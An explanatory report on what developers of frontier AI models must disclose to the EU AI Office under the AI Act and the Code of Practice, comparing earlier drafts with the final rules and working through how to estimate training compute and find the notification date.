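# What frontier AI developers must tell the EU AI Office before training and before release

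## Who must report to the AI Office, and under which rules

The Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, or the AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Most of its rules concern AI systems, which are finished products such as a chatbot or a tool for screening job applicants. Chapter V concerns the large models on which companies build those products.

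Chapter V has two tiers of duties. Every company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market must keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform the businesses that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. Companies whose models carry "systemic risk" must also evaluate those models, assess and reduce their risks, secure them against theft and misuse, notify the authorities of them and report serious incidents. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on these rules, a free and open-source licence can lift some of the first-tier duties, but not for a model with systemic risk.

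Companies report to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive body. The Commission alone enforces Chapter V, and it does so through the AI Office. A national regulator that needs information about a model can ask the AI Office to request it. Legal texts often refer to notifying "the Commission", but in practice companies send the document to the AI Office through EU SEND, the submission platform that the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* tell them to use.

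### Which models count

The definitions come from Article 3 of the Act. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets them, often adding a number where the Act has none.

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into a variety of downstream systems or applications. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Under the Commission's rule of thumb, a model probably qualifies if its training compute exceeds 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The rule has exceptions. A model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech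 falls outside the definition, and a model below the compute threshold still qualifies if it can handle a wide range of tasks.

The upper tier of general-purpose models, those with systemic risk, is the one that matters to developers of the largest models. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain. High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The bar therefore rises as the best models improve, and the Commission accepts that it is not fixed.

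A model enters this tier if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes once cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, or if the Commission designates it as having equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

### Who is the provider, and when is a model on the market

The duties fall on the provider. A company or person becomes the provider by creating a general-purpose AI model, or having someone else create it, and then putting it on the market under their own name or brand, even if they charge nothing for it. A company that commissions a model from another company and releases it under its own brand is therefore the provider. When a developer uploads its model to a public repository, the developer, not the repository's host, remains the provider.

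A company places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU, for distribution or use, in the course of a commercial activity. The European Commission counts providing the model through a programming interface, a download, a cloud service, a copy on a customer's own servers, or a chatbot or mobile app with the model inside. It also counts a model that a company uses only internally, if that use is essential for providing a product or service to others or affects the rights of people in the EU. How far this last example applies to unreleased models is disputed.

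Article 2(1)(a) covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether established in the Union or in a third country. A provider from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before doing so. A developer that sells only to customers outside the EU can still be covered. Suppose an American developer supplies a model to a firm in Singapore, which builds it into a product and sells that product in Europe. In the Commission's view, the model has reached the EU market and the American developer is its provider, unless the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use of the model in the EU. In that case, the Singaporean firm becomes the provider and takes on the duties.

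### When a modifier becomes a provider

Many companies take someone else's model and train it further. The Act does not specify when this makes them providers, so the Commission supplied a test. A company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute for the modification as an indication of such a difference.

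If the original model took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, a modifier would have to use more than a third of that, 2 × 10^25 FLOP, to exceed the modification threshold. Developers do not always publish their training compute. If a modifier neither knows nor can estimate the original figure, the Commission instead uses a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24, which is one-sixth of the threshold in the example. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP.

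If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version does too, so the modifier must notify the Commission and carry out all the second-tier duties. The Commission reasons that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how so large a modification will change the risk. For the first-tier duties, the modifier documents only the modification and the data used for it. The Commission conceded in 2025 that few modifications met the test, and called it primarily forward-looking.

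These rules apply when someone other than the original provider modifies a model. When the original provider trains its own model further, the Commission treats the result as a later stage of the same model. Fine-tuning through a programming interface is harder to classify, because the customer chooses the data while the developer usually keeps control of the model's weights (the numerical parameters set during training). The Commission says control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding whose modification it is.

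### What binds, and how strongly

A provider has to work with three documents of quite different legal force.

The Act is binding law, and breaches can bring fines.

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 are not binding on providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a provider that departs from them will probably have to defend itself. The 10^25 threshold is in the Act, but the 10^23 criterion and the one-third rule for modifiers are only in the guidelines, and a court could reject either.

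The Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, is voluntary. Independent experts prepared it with input from industry and others. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are open to all providers of general-purpose models. The third chapter, on safety and security, is for the small number of providers whose models pose systemic risk. It introduces two large documents that the Act does not name. The Framework describes how a developer handles systemic risk across the company, and the Model Report covers the risks and safeguards of a particular model. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

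An "adequate" rating gives a code's signatories less legal protection than the word suggests. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation amending the AI Act, states that such codes "have limited legal effect" and do not grant a presumption of conformity. Harmonised standards, the formal technical standards meant to succeed the Code, do grant one, so a company that follows them counts as compliant until someone shows otherwise. A signatory of the Code could in principle carry out every measure and still be found to have breached the Act.

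### What signing gains, and the route for those who do not sign

The main reason to sign the Code is an easier relationship with the regulator. The European Commission has said that for signatories it will focus on monitoring whether they adhere to the Code, and that it may treat commitments they have carried out as a mitigating factor when it sets a fine. The AI Office also promised that during the first year, which ended on 2 August 2026, it would regard signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith.

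A provider that stays out of the Code breaks no rule, but it must show by "alternative adequate means" that it meets the Act's requirements, and argue to the Commission that those means are adequate. Under the guidelines, the provider reports its measures to the AI Office and explains how they secure compliance, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the measures in the Code. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, since the AI Office will know less about how the provider works. Likewise, a provider that opts out of one chapter loses the benefit of the Code for the duties that chapter covers.

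The US administration objected to this arrangement and accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, published by the news service MLex. The accusation is overstated, because the Act provides an alternative route and at least one large American developer has declined to sign. But it has some merit, because if the suggested way to show compliance without the Code is a comparison with the Code, its contents also influence what non-signatories do.

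As of 9 September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo and Pleias. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It has the same commitments on the Framework and the Model Report as a full signatory, but it must demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright by other means.

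Meta is not on the list, and Bertuzzi reported in August 2025 that it had declined to sign. Other absences are harder to interpret, because the Commission does not publish refusals and warns that some signatures may take time to appear. Kroet (2025) reported in Euronews that the first group of signatories had some 26 companies. There are now 22, including xAI, and the Commission does not explain the difference on the list. The total matters less than it might appear, because providers without a systemic-risk model may also sign, and they should have no Model Reports to submit until they develop one.

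### From which date

The duties in Chapter V have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission could not enforce them for the first year, but it insisted that they were already law. It expected any provider that was training or planning a systemic-risk model on that date, for later release in the EU, to notify it within two weeks. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) says these include powers to request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and require corrective measures.

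Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This exception may also cover later upgrades to those models. In its guidelines, the European Commission dates a model's life from the start of its large pre-training run, the long first stage in which it acquires its general abilities, and treats everything the same provider later makes from that run as the same model. It also applies the 2027 deadline to older models throughout their life. A provider's 2026 upgrade to a model it was already selling in early 2025 would therefore seem to keep the later deadline, while a model from a new pre-training run would not. This interpretation relies on the guidelines' broad notion of a model, so it has only as much force as the guidelines themselves.

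The Omnibus changed none of these dates. It became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It is best known for postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The National Law Review noted that the provisions on general-purpose models continue as planned. The amendments do not change Articles 51 to 55, which contain the classification rules and the providers' duties.

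Two changes have a limited effect on model providers. The European Parliament and Council removed the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity across the EU by approving it through an implementing act. The Code therefore stays voluntary, and the passage in the 2025 guidelines that mentions this power is out of date. They also widened the AI Office's authority over AI systems. With some exceptions, it now supervises a system built on a general-purpose model whenever the same corporate group developed both, and it has new powers to inspect the system. A developer that sells a chatbot built on its own model will therefore answer to the AI Office under one set of rules for the chatbot and another for the model.

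### The four moments for reporting

A provider that can foresee its model passing the 10^25 threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing this, which can be before the main training run begins. A signatory of the Code also gives the AI Office its Framework around the time it makes its safety and security decisions, and must provide a Model Report on the particular model by the time of release. Every provider of a model with systemic risk, whether or not it has signed the Code, must report serious incidents without undue delay.

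## Which early disclosures are binding and which were dropped in drafting

Of these four disclosures, the AI Act requires only the notification and the serious-incident reports. The Framework and the Model Report are promises by signatories to the Code. Drafts of the Code, and press coverage of them, also mention duties that are not in force, such as giving notice two weeks before training or warning the AI Office of "substantial systemic risk".

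Independent chairs and vice-chairs selected by the AI Office wrote three public drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The final safety chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), followed in July. The drafts were not binding, and in the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs warned that they might still add, remove or modify measures. Readers could still mistake the drafts for future law because the Commission then had the power, since lost, to give a finished code general validity across the EU. *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder, cited that power and concluded that the draft's external tests could become mandatory.

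The table compares the first draft with the current rules at four points in a model's development. The first draft's "safety report" later became the Model Report.

| Moment | First draft, November 2024 | Final rule | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Estimate training compute before the run and notify the AI Office if the model would have systemic risk | Nothing in the Code. Article 52(1) requires notification within two weeks of meeting the condition or knowing that the model will meet it | Binding on every provider, signatory or not |
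| Before safety or security decisions | Send the safety report ahead of the decision it concerns; give access to the latest Framework | Give access to the Framework within five business days of confirming it; no notice of individual decisions | Voluntary commitment by signatories |
| Before release | Send the safety report before placing the model on the market | Provide the Model Report by the time of release, or up to 15 business days later under certain conditions | Voluntary commitment by signatories |
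| On signs of substantial risk | Notify the AI Office on "strong reason to believe" that substantial systemic risk might materialise | No separate notice; update the Model Report and report serious incidents | Updates are a voluntary commitment; serious-incident reporting is binding on every provider of a model with systemic risk |

### Notice before training

Measure 20 of the first draft covered notifications and had four parts. Under Sub-Measure 20.1, signatories would, "before starting a training run", estimate the compute they intended to use and notify the AI Office if that amount put the model in the systemic-risk tier. Both the estimate and the notice seem to have been due before the run began, but the chairs did not say how long before.

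The Decoder reported this as a duty to notify "two weeks before the start of training". The draft contains no such deadline. The two weeks probably come from Article 52(1) of the Act, which the draft quotes in a box just above the commitment. That article gives a provider at most two weeks to give notice *after* its model meets the condition, or after the provider learns that it will.

Suppose a developer calculates on 1 March that its next model will pass the threshold, and starts training on 3 March. According to The Decoder, it should have notified the AI Office by 17 February, before it had done the calculation. Under the first draft, it would have had until training began on 3 March. The Act requires it to notify the office "without delay" and by 15 March at the latest, 12 days into training.

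The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, moved closer to the Act. Signatories would still estimate their compute before training, but would then have two weeks to notify. They could skip the notice if they had strong reason to believe they would not put the model on the EU market. The chairs explained that companies train some models purely for internal purposes or as preliminary experiments. The draft also added a requirement that signatories state in the notice whether they considered their current Framework adequate for the new model.

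The chairs also recorded two objections to the compute estimate. The first was that it would impose an additional obligation on providers. The chairs replied that such runs cost so much that companies are unlikely to start one without a reasonable estimate of what it will take. This is convincing for a single planned run, but less so for a model that a company keeps training in stages it did not budget for at the start. The second objection, from providers, was that there were no clear standards for estimating compute. The chairs partly accepted this and tied the estimate to best practice or AI Office guidance where these exist.

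The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) still included a commitment to notify the AI Office of models that meet the condition. The final text has no commitment on notifications and no measure on estimating compute before training. Samwald and colleagues assume that a signatory has notified the Commission under Article 52(1), and use the date of that notification to set a deadline for the Framework.

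They do not explain the removal. One likely reason is that the chapter calls itself a guide to Articles 53 and 55, while the duty to notify is in Article 52, which the Commission covered in separate guidelines the same month. The change makes little practical difference to developers. They must notify whether or not they sign the Code, and without an estimate they will struggle to know when their two weeks to do so begin. But they can no longer rely on the second draft's exemption for models not meant for the EU market, and must instead base any such argument on the Act and the guidelines.

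### Notice before a safety or security decision

The first draft would have given the AI Office a much closer view of companies' internal decisions. Under Sub-Measure 20.3, signatories would send their safety reports "ahead of the decisions they pertain to", with release as the main example. The chairs wanted a report on every systemic-risk model a signatory developed, at appropriate points in both development and deployment. During training, signatories would gather evidence at regular milestones, such as every fourfold increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for more efficient training methods), and update a report in progress.

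A company deciding halfway through training whether to continue might therefore have had to send the AI Office its risk assessment first. The report had to be the one the company used internally for the decision, so the company could not prepare a more flattering version for the regulator. Signatories would also have stated in their Framework when a decision needed input or authorisation from outsiders, including the AI Office.

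Most of this disappeared over the next two drafts. In the second draft, the chairs made the report due at release and clarified that signatories had to disclose whether outsiders had a say in their decisions, but did not have to give outsiders a say. In the third, they limited the report to models that a signatory makes available on the market and its reasons for doing so. Signatories no longer had to report separately on decisions during development.

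The final text does not require signatories to warn the AI Office before individual safety or security decisions. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory decides for itself whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable, and may continue developing, releasing or using the model only if it decides they are. Otherwise, it must take steps such as restricting or withdrawing the model, add safeguards and assess the risks again. A signatory also sets its own goal for security against theft, and may replace the protections listed in the Code with others that achieve the same objectives if it justifies the replacements in the Model Report.

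The appendices contain no such duty either. Appendix 4 lists security measures, from multi-factor authentication to encryption of the model's parameters, but does not require notice of any of them. The four appendices mention the AI Office only twice. The first mention is in the rule that an older model can serve as a safe point of comparison for a new one if, among other conditions, the AI Office has received the older model's Model Report. The second says that smaller companies may contact the AI Office for help with external evaluations.

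The AI Office does receive the company's general policy, called the Framework. The first draft gave it access to "the latest version", with no deadline. The chairs tightened this in the second draft, requiring an unredacted copy within five business days of a confirmed update, and the final text keeps both conditions. The five days run from the company's approval of the document, not from any later decision under it. The Framework sets out the levels of risk the company has defined and the safeguards it plans for each. The AI Office learns how the company applied the policy to a particular model from the Model Report, or by asking. Signatories must keep track of their "key decisions" on systemic risk so that they can answer such a request.

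The second draft would have required signatories to send the AI Office their own assessment of whether their Framework was adequate, along with the Framework itself. The final Code (Samwald et al.) still requires an assessment, which must now also record any failures by the company to follow its Framework. But signatories are only required to send the Framework and its updates, so the AI Office will see a list of those failures only if it asks for one.

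### The report before release

Under the first draft, the AI Office would have received the safety report before the model went on sale, though the chairs did not say how long before. The second draft made the report due "by the time" of release, and the chairs encouraged signatories, but did not require them, to send it two weeks earlier. This lead time applied to release, not to training.

The final text drops the encouragement and allows some reports to arrive late. A signatory may delay the full Model Report by up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith and the signatory supplies an interim version without delay. The final text keeps a different two-week period, requiring signatories to confirm their Framework at least two weeks before release. This confirmation is an internal approval, but the AI Office should receive the Framework within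 five business days of it.

The European Commission's second draft explains the first of these changes. Providers worried that submitting the report "might suggest requiring approval before deployment", so the chairs moved the due date to rule out that interpretation. Providers also feared that external testing could become a de facto pre-approval regime, while other stakeholders strongly urged mandatory testing before release.

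The first draft gave the AI Office no general power to block a release, though the providers had a point that it might look that way. The draft would have given officials time to read a company's justification and ask questions before the public could use the model. Now they may first see the justification on the day of release.

After the first draft, CSIS, a Washington think tank, anticipated this kind of outcome in *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. CSIS noted that model providers made up only 4 per cent of the participants in the drafting process but had their own workshops with the AI Office, and it expected their feedback to carry great weight because they would have to implement the rules. The chairs' notes on notifications in the second draft fit that prediction because the only objectors they name are providers. But the chairs kept the compute estimate in that draft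 despite the complaints.

Industry and civil society groups both remained dissatisfied in 2025. An industry position paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, criticised provisions as too complex and as going beyond the Act. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a civil society group, objected that the requirements "move further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act". These were general criticisms of the draft, so they do not explain why the chairs removed any particular notice.

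### Notice of substantial systemic risk

Sub-Measure 20.4 of the first draft was a single sentence committing signatories to notify the AI Office if they had "strong reason to believe substantial systemic risk might materialise". The commitment applied at any time, even if nobody had been harmed. The chairs knew the wording was vague and asked participants what would count as a strong reason.

The second draft did not answer that question. The opening sentence of its commitment on notifications still mentioned "substantial systemic risks", qualified by "where appropriate", but none of the four measures under the commitment covered them. The chairs' notes do not explain why. The third draft dropped the phrase from the commitment and instead committed Signatories to regularly notifying the AI Office of how they were implementing the Code. The final text replaces that duty with the Framework,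 the Model Report and answers on request.

The final text has no separate notice of substantial systemic risk in its ten commitments or its appendices. Appendix 1 describes what makes a risk systemic to help signatories identify such risks, but it contains no instruction to alert anyone.

Some of the same information will reach the AI Office in other ways. A signatory must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety has been materially undermined, for example because the model has gained new capabilities. The deadline is "a reasonable amount of time", which is loose for urgent news. The Framework must also estimate when the company expects to have a model in a higher risk tier than any it has built so far. This forecast gives the AI Office some early warning, but the company may give a range of dates.

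Serious-incident reports are faster and required by law. They cover a model's whole life, including the period before release, but are required only when an incident has actually occurred. The first draft would also have required signatories to report near misses, which are situations that could have become serious incidents but did not. The second draft only encouraged this. Under the final text, a near miss does not have to be reported on its own, but it can be grounds for updating a Model Report, and data on near misses may have to be included in the report on a related serious incident.

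This leaves a gap before release. If a signatory discovered during testing that an unreleased model could help an amateur produce a dangerous pathogen, Sub-Measure 20.4 would probably have required it to notify the AI Office. Under the final Code, the signatory may not proceed until it has made the risk acceptable, but if it shelves the model and no incident occurs, it has no specific duty to report what it found. It might still disclose the discovery if it revised its Framework in response, because every revision must include a changelog explaining what changed and why.

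## Estimating training compute and finding the notification date

The notification depends on the model's training compute and the day the developer learns that this compute will pass 10^25 FLOP.

### The two triggers

Under the current text of the European Commission's *Article 52*, the two-week notification period starts when the model meets the condition for systemic risk or when "it becomes known that it will be met", whichever comes first. The provider must also act "without delay", so a company with a finished estimate should not routinely take the full two weeks.

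The second trigger matters more in practice, because companies plan large training runs well ahead. The EU's legislators reasoned in recital 112, an explanatory passage at the front of the Act, that developers allocate compute in advance and can therefore tell before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold. They wanted the AI Office to be able to anticipate new models, especially those a company plans to release openly, because compliance may be harder to ensure after such a release (full text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*).

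The European Commission's guidelines go further. Because companies plan and allocate compute before the large pre-training run, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before that run starts. If the estimate reaches the threshold, the provider should notify within two weeks. If it does not, the provider should monitor its actual and expected compute for the rest of the model's life. The Commission also seems to lower the standard of knowledge. Under the Act, the provider must know that the model will meet the condition, but under the guidelines it is enough that the provider can "reasonably foresee" that this is "reasonably likely". A court might decide that this goes beyond the Act.

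The Commission currently recognises only two triggers for notification: passing 10^25 FLOP of training compute, and making a large modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities. Article 52(1) refers to high-impact capabilities in general, so it could also cover a model that matched the best in the world after only 5 × 10^24 FLOP of training. Under the current triggers, the developer of such a model would take on the second-tier duties as soon as the model matched the best, but would not have to tell anyone.

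### What counts towards the total

As a general rule, the Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including everything that directly updates its parameters. It lists some exceptions and warns that the list may change.

| Computation | Include it? | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes | All of these update the model's parameters |
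| Generating synthetic training data that is not public | Yes | Include samples the developer later discarded |
| Training other models whose weights go into this one | Yes | Applies to merging, averaging and starting from existing weights |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No | Developers may be unable to tell it from other public data |
| Exploratory research and failed data experiments | No | They help only through what people learn from them |
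| Evaluations and red-teaming (simulated attacks on the model) | No | They diagnose the model and do not improve it |
| Training the parent model in distillation | No | Applies even if the parent is an earlier version of the same model |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No | These help to train the main model |

The rule on discarded data can make a large difference to the compute total. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute used to generate all 100. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), estimates that running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), and training takes about six. Suppose the model generates its own samples and they are all the same length.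 Generating 100 samples then takes 200 units of compute, and training on 10 of them takes 60. A developer that counted only the training would report 60 units instead of 260, less than a quarter of the true figure.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that merges two separately trained models has to count the compute that went into both. Erben and colleagues recommended counting only the larger model, because merging draws on existing abilities and does not necessarily create new ones. They conceded that this could let a developer hide compute by combining one large model with several slightly smaller ones. The Commission's rule makes that harder. For example, merging two models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP gives a total of 1.2 × 10^25 under the guidelines, which is above the 10^25 threshold, but only 6 × 10^24 if just one model is counted.

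Distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, is probably the biggest gap in how compute is counted. A developer could spend 10^26 FLOP on a parent model and 5 × 10^24 on a smaller model distilled from it. The smaller model would stay below the threshold however much of the parent's ability it gained. The developer would have to count the compute used to generate private training data with the parent, but not the compute used to train the parent.

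The guidelines do not deal directly with a large training run that crashes. Under the Commission's general rule, a developer that throws away the weights and starts again could leave out the compute from the first attempt, but one that resumes from a saved copy would have to count all the compute used to produce that copy.

### Two ways to calculate it

Providers may estimate training compute by any method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30 per cent and document their assumptions. The Commission describes two methods.

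The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the time they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they actually achieve:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

Suppose a developer plans to train a model for 60 days on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each chip has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second, and the developer expects to achieve 40 per cent of it. Sixty days is 5,184,000 seconds, so the calculation is:

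16,000 × 5,184,000 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.40 ≈ 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP

This is a realistic size for a large run. According to Erben and colleagues, Meta used 16,384 H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in 2024.

Utilisation is the least certain of the four inputs. Erben and colleagues give a usual range of 20 to 60 per cent for language models. At 20 per cent, the planned run would still use 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and it would fall to the threshold only at about 12 per cent. The developer can therefore be confident that the run will exceed the threshold even if its engineers have greatly overestimated utilisation.

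Using the peak speed for the wrong precision can also distort the estimate. The figure of 9.9 × 10^14 is for calculations with 16-bit numbers, and chips typically work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. If the developer trained in 8-bit and achieved 40 per cent of the higher peak, its total would be about 6.6 × 10^25, and using the 16-bit peak would give only half that. A developer that changes the number of chips partway through should calculate each period separately and add the results.

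The architecture method needs no information about chips. For a large language model of the usual design, the approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on each token. Running the model forwards takes about two, and the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters, takes about four. If the developer's model has 300 billion parameters and will train on 18 trillion tokens, the estimate is 6 × (3 × 10^11) × (1.8 × 10^13), or about 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The two methods give results within 2 per cent of each other.

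This formula assumes that the model uses all its parameters for every token, but many models do not. A "mixture-of-experts" model uses only some of them at a time, and Erben and colleagues advise counting only the active parameters. If the 300-billion-parameter model used 30 billion for each token, the estimate would fall to 3.2 × 10^24, well below the threshold. The formula also leaves out some of the compute needed to process very long texts, though the effect is usually small. For Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10^25, compared with 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation.

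Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation because it is simple, works for any training technique and reveals less about how a company builds its models. But chip records do not separate out the computation that counts. They also do not cover work done on someone else's machines, such as when a developer buys synthetic data from another company's model through an API. The developer then has to estimate the computation and should explain how it did so.

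The 30 per cent tolerance makes no difference in the example, since even an overestimate of that size would leave the total at 2.3 × 10^25. It matters for estimates between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, where the true figure could be on either side of the 10^25 threshold. Under the guidelines, the provider acts on the estimate itself, so at 1.1 × 10^25 it should notify, even though the true figure may be lower, and at 9 × 10^24 it should keep monitoring its compute. A company cannot simply choose the bottom of its range, because the estimate has to reflect its best judgement.

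### Finding the date

The developer in the example approves its training plan on 1 March 2027, with the estimate of 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP attached, and schedules training to start on 5 April.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The developer approves the plan and knows the model will pass the threshold |
| 15 March | Last day to notify the Commission |
| 5 April | Training starts |
| 23 April | Training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, after about 18 days |
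| 4 June | Training ends at about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP |

The AI Office learns of the model at least three weeks before training starts, but only because this developer settled its plan five weeks ahead. Neither the Act nor the final Code guarantees notice before training, and the two-week deadline in Article 52(1) can easily fall after training starts.

Erben and colleagues tried to work out when developers know that a model will reach the compute threshold. They divided development into six stages, from planning the infrastructure, 3 to 12 months before training, to the end of the run. They thought the best time to notify was when a company commits its resources to the final run, which they placed between a few days and two weeks before the start. A developer that first knew at that stage and took the full two weeks allowed would notify on the first day of training at the earliest. Elsewhere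 in the study, they suggest that developers know one to three weeks ahead and finalise their compute allocation three to four weeks ahead. These differences suggest that outsiders know little about these decisions, and Erben and colleagues admit that the process is not transparent to them.

Erben and colleagues also expect the question to become harder, because some companies may move towards training a model continuously, without a clear beginning or end. In that case, they would start the notification period when the company commits to a training programme that it expects to pass the threshold within a defined period. The Commission has not gone into this much detail, but its instruction to monitor compute throughout a model's life also covers continuous training.

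### A model that passes the line later

Suppose another developer has trained a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP. It did not have to notify, because the total was below the threshold. It now plans a round of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. The developer expects this to take 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which would bring the cumulative total to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

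The developer has to notify within two weeks of knowing that the new run will go ahead at that size. It cannot wait until the model passes the compute threshold, about two-thirds of the way through the run. If the developer had already planned reinforcement learning on this scale before pre-training, it should have included that compute in its first estimate and notified then.

The estimate of 3 × 10^24 should include the compute used to generate all of the model's attempts during the run, including failed ones, because they are private synthetic data. It need not include the compute used to train a separate reward model to score the attempts. The guidelines do not mention the compute used to run that reward model. Erben and colleagues would count it, which also seems the safer reading of the Commission's general rule.

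Training compute used after the first version of a model goes on sale should still count toward the cumulative total, because the Commission treats later training by the same provider as part of the same model. One could argue otherwise from recital 111, which describes cumulative compute in terms of work to improve a model "prior to deployment".

### Mistakes that lead to a late notice

A developer that counts only the final run can easily underestimate its training compute. In the last example, pre-training used 8 × 10^24 FLOP and reinforcement learning will use 3 × 10^24. Neither passes the threshold alone, so a company that keeps separate budgets for separate teams might not notice that the total does. It might also miss the compute used for synthetic data if a different department generates it. A developer can avoid these errors by keeping one running total for each model from the start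 of pre-training and updating it whenever someone approves more training.

Waiting for the model to pass the threshold is a worse mistake because it ignores information the developer already has. In the main example, a company that started counting its two weeks on 23 April would notify by 7 May, 53 days late and more than halfway through training. Article 52(1) does refer to the moment when a model meets the condition, but that trigger is useful mainly when total compute grows unexpectedly.

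It is harder to say when a developer with uncertain plans knows that its model will pass the threshold. It may know this before it has settled the details. Suppose that in February, the developer in the main example had already committed to the run but was still choosing between 45 and 75 days of training on the same chips. The shorter run would use about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP and the longer one 4.1 × 10^25. Both exceed the threshold, so the two weeks would begin in February, before the formal approval of 1 March. If the developer were instead unsure whether to train the model at all, it would have a better case for waiting until its board had voted, since companies often change their plans.

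Erben and colleagues asked for clear standards on what counts as "reasonable certainty", but the guidelines do not set a numerical standard. A cautious developer can check whether the smallest version of the plan it seriously expects to carry out would exceed 10^25 FLOP, and record the date when the answer became yes.

### Checking a declared figure

The AI Office mostly has to rely on what developers tell it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that neither the EU nor the United States has set up an independent technical way to verify reported training compute or detect undisclosed runs.

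The simplest check is to compare several estimates of the same run's compute. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report one estimate based on hardware and another based on architecture, which the AI Office could compare with each other and with the energy the run consumed. The AI Office has a legal basis for requesting this information because every provider's technical documentation must cover the compute used, the training time and the energy consumption. It can also formally demand information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office first used that power on 29 August 2026, in requests about safety and security and about copyright and training data.

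These comparisons can only catch large discrepancies. Honest estimates by the two methods can differ by a factor of two, and Erben and colleagues suggest treating a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. A developer whose model took 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train could report 9 × 10^24, just under the threshold, and a careful regulator might attribute the difference to the choice of method. The developer in the main example would have to understate its figure by a factor of more than three, which is harder to explain that way. The comparisons are therefore least useful for models near the threshold, where a developer has the most to gain from a small adjustment. They also fail if the developer falsifies all the inputs consistently.

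Evidence from outside the developer would be stronger. Cloud providers hold billing and performance records that could show the approximate size of a customer's training run. But Erben and colleagues note that about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, so the AI Office would need help from foreign governments or voluntary cooperation from cloud providers. The records are also less independent when the cloud provider and the developer belong to the same group. A determined developer might also split its training between several cloud providers.

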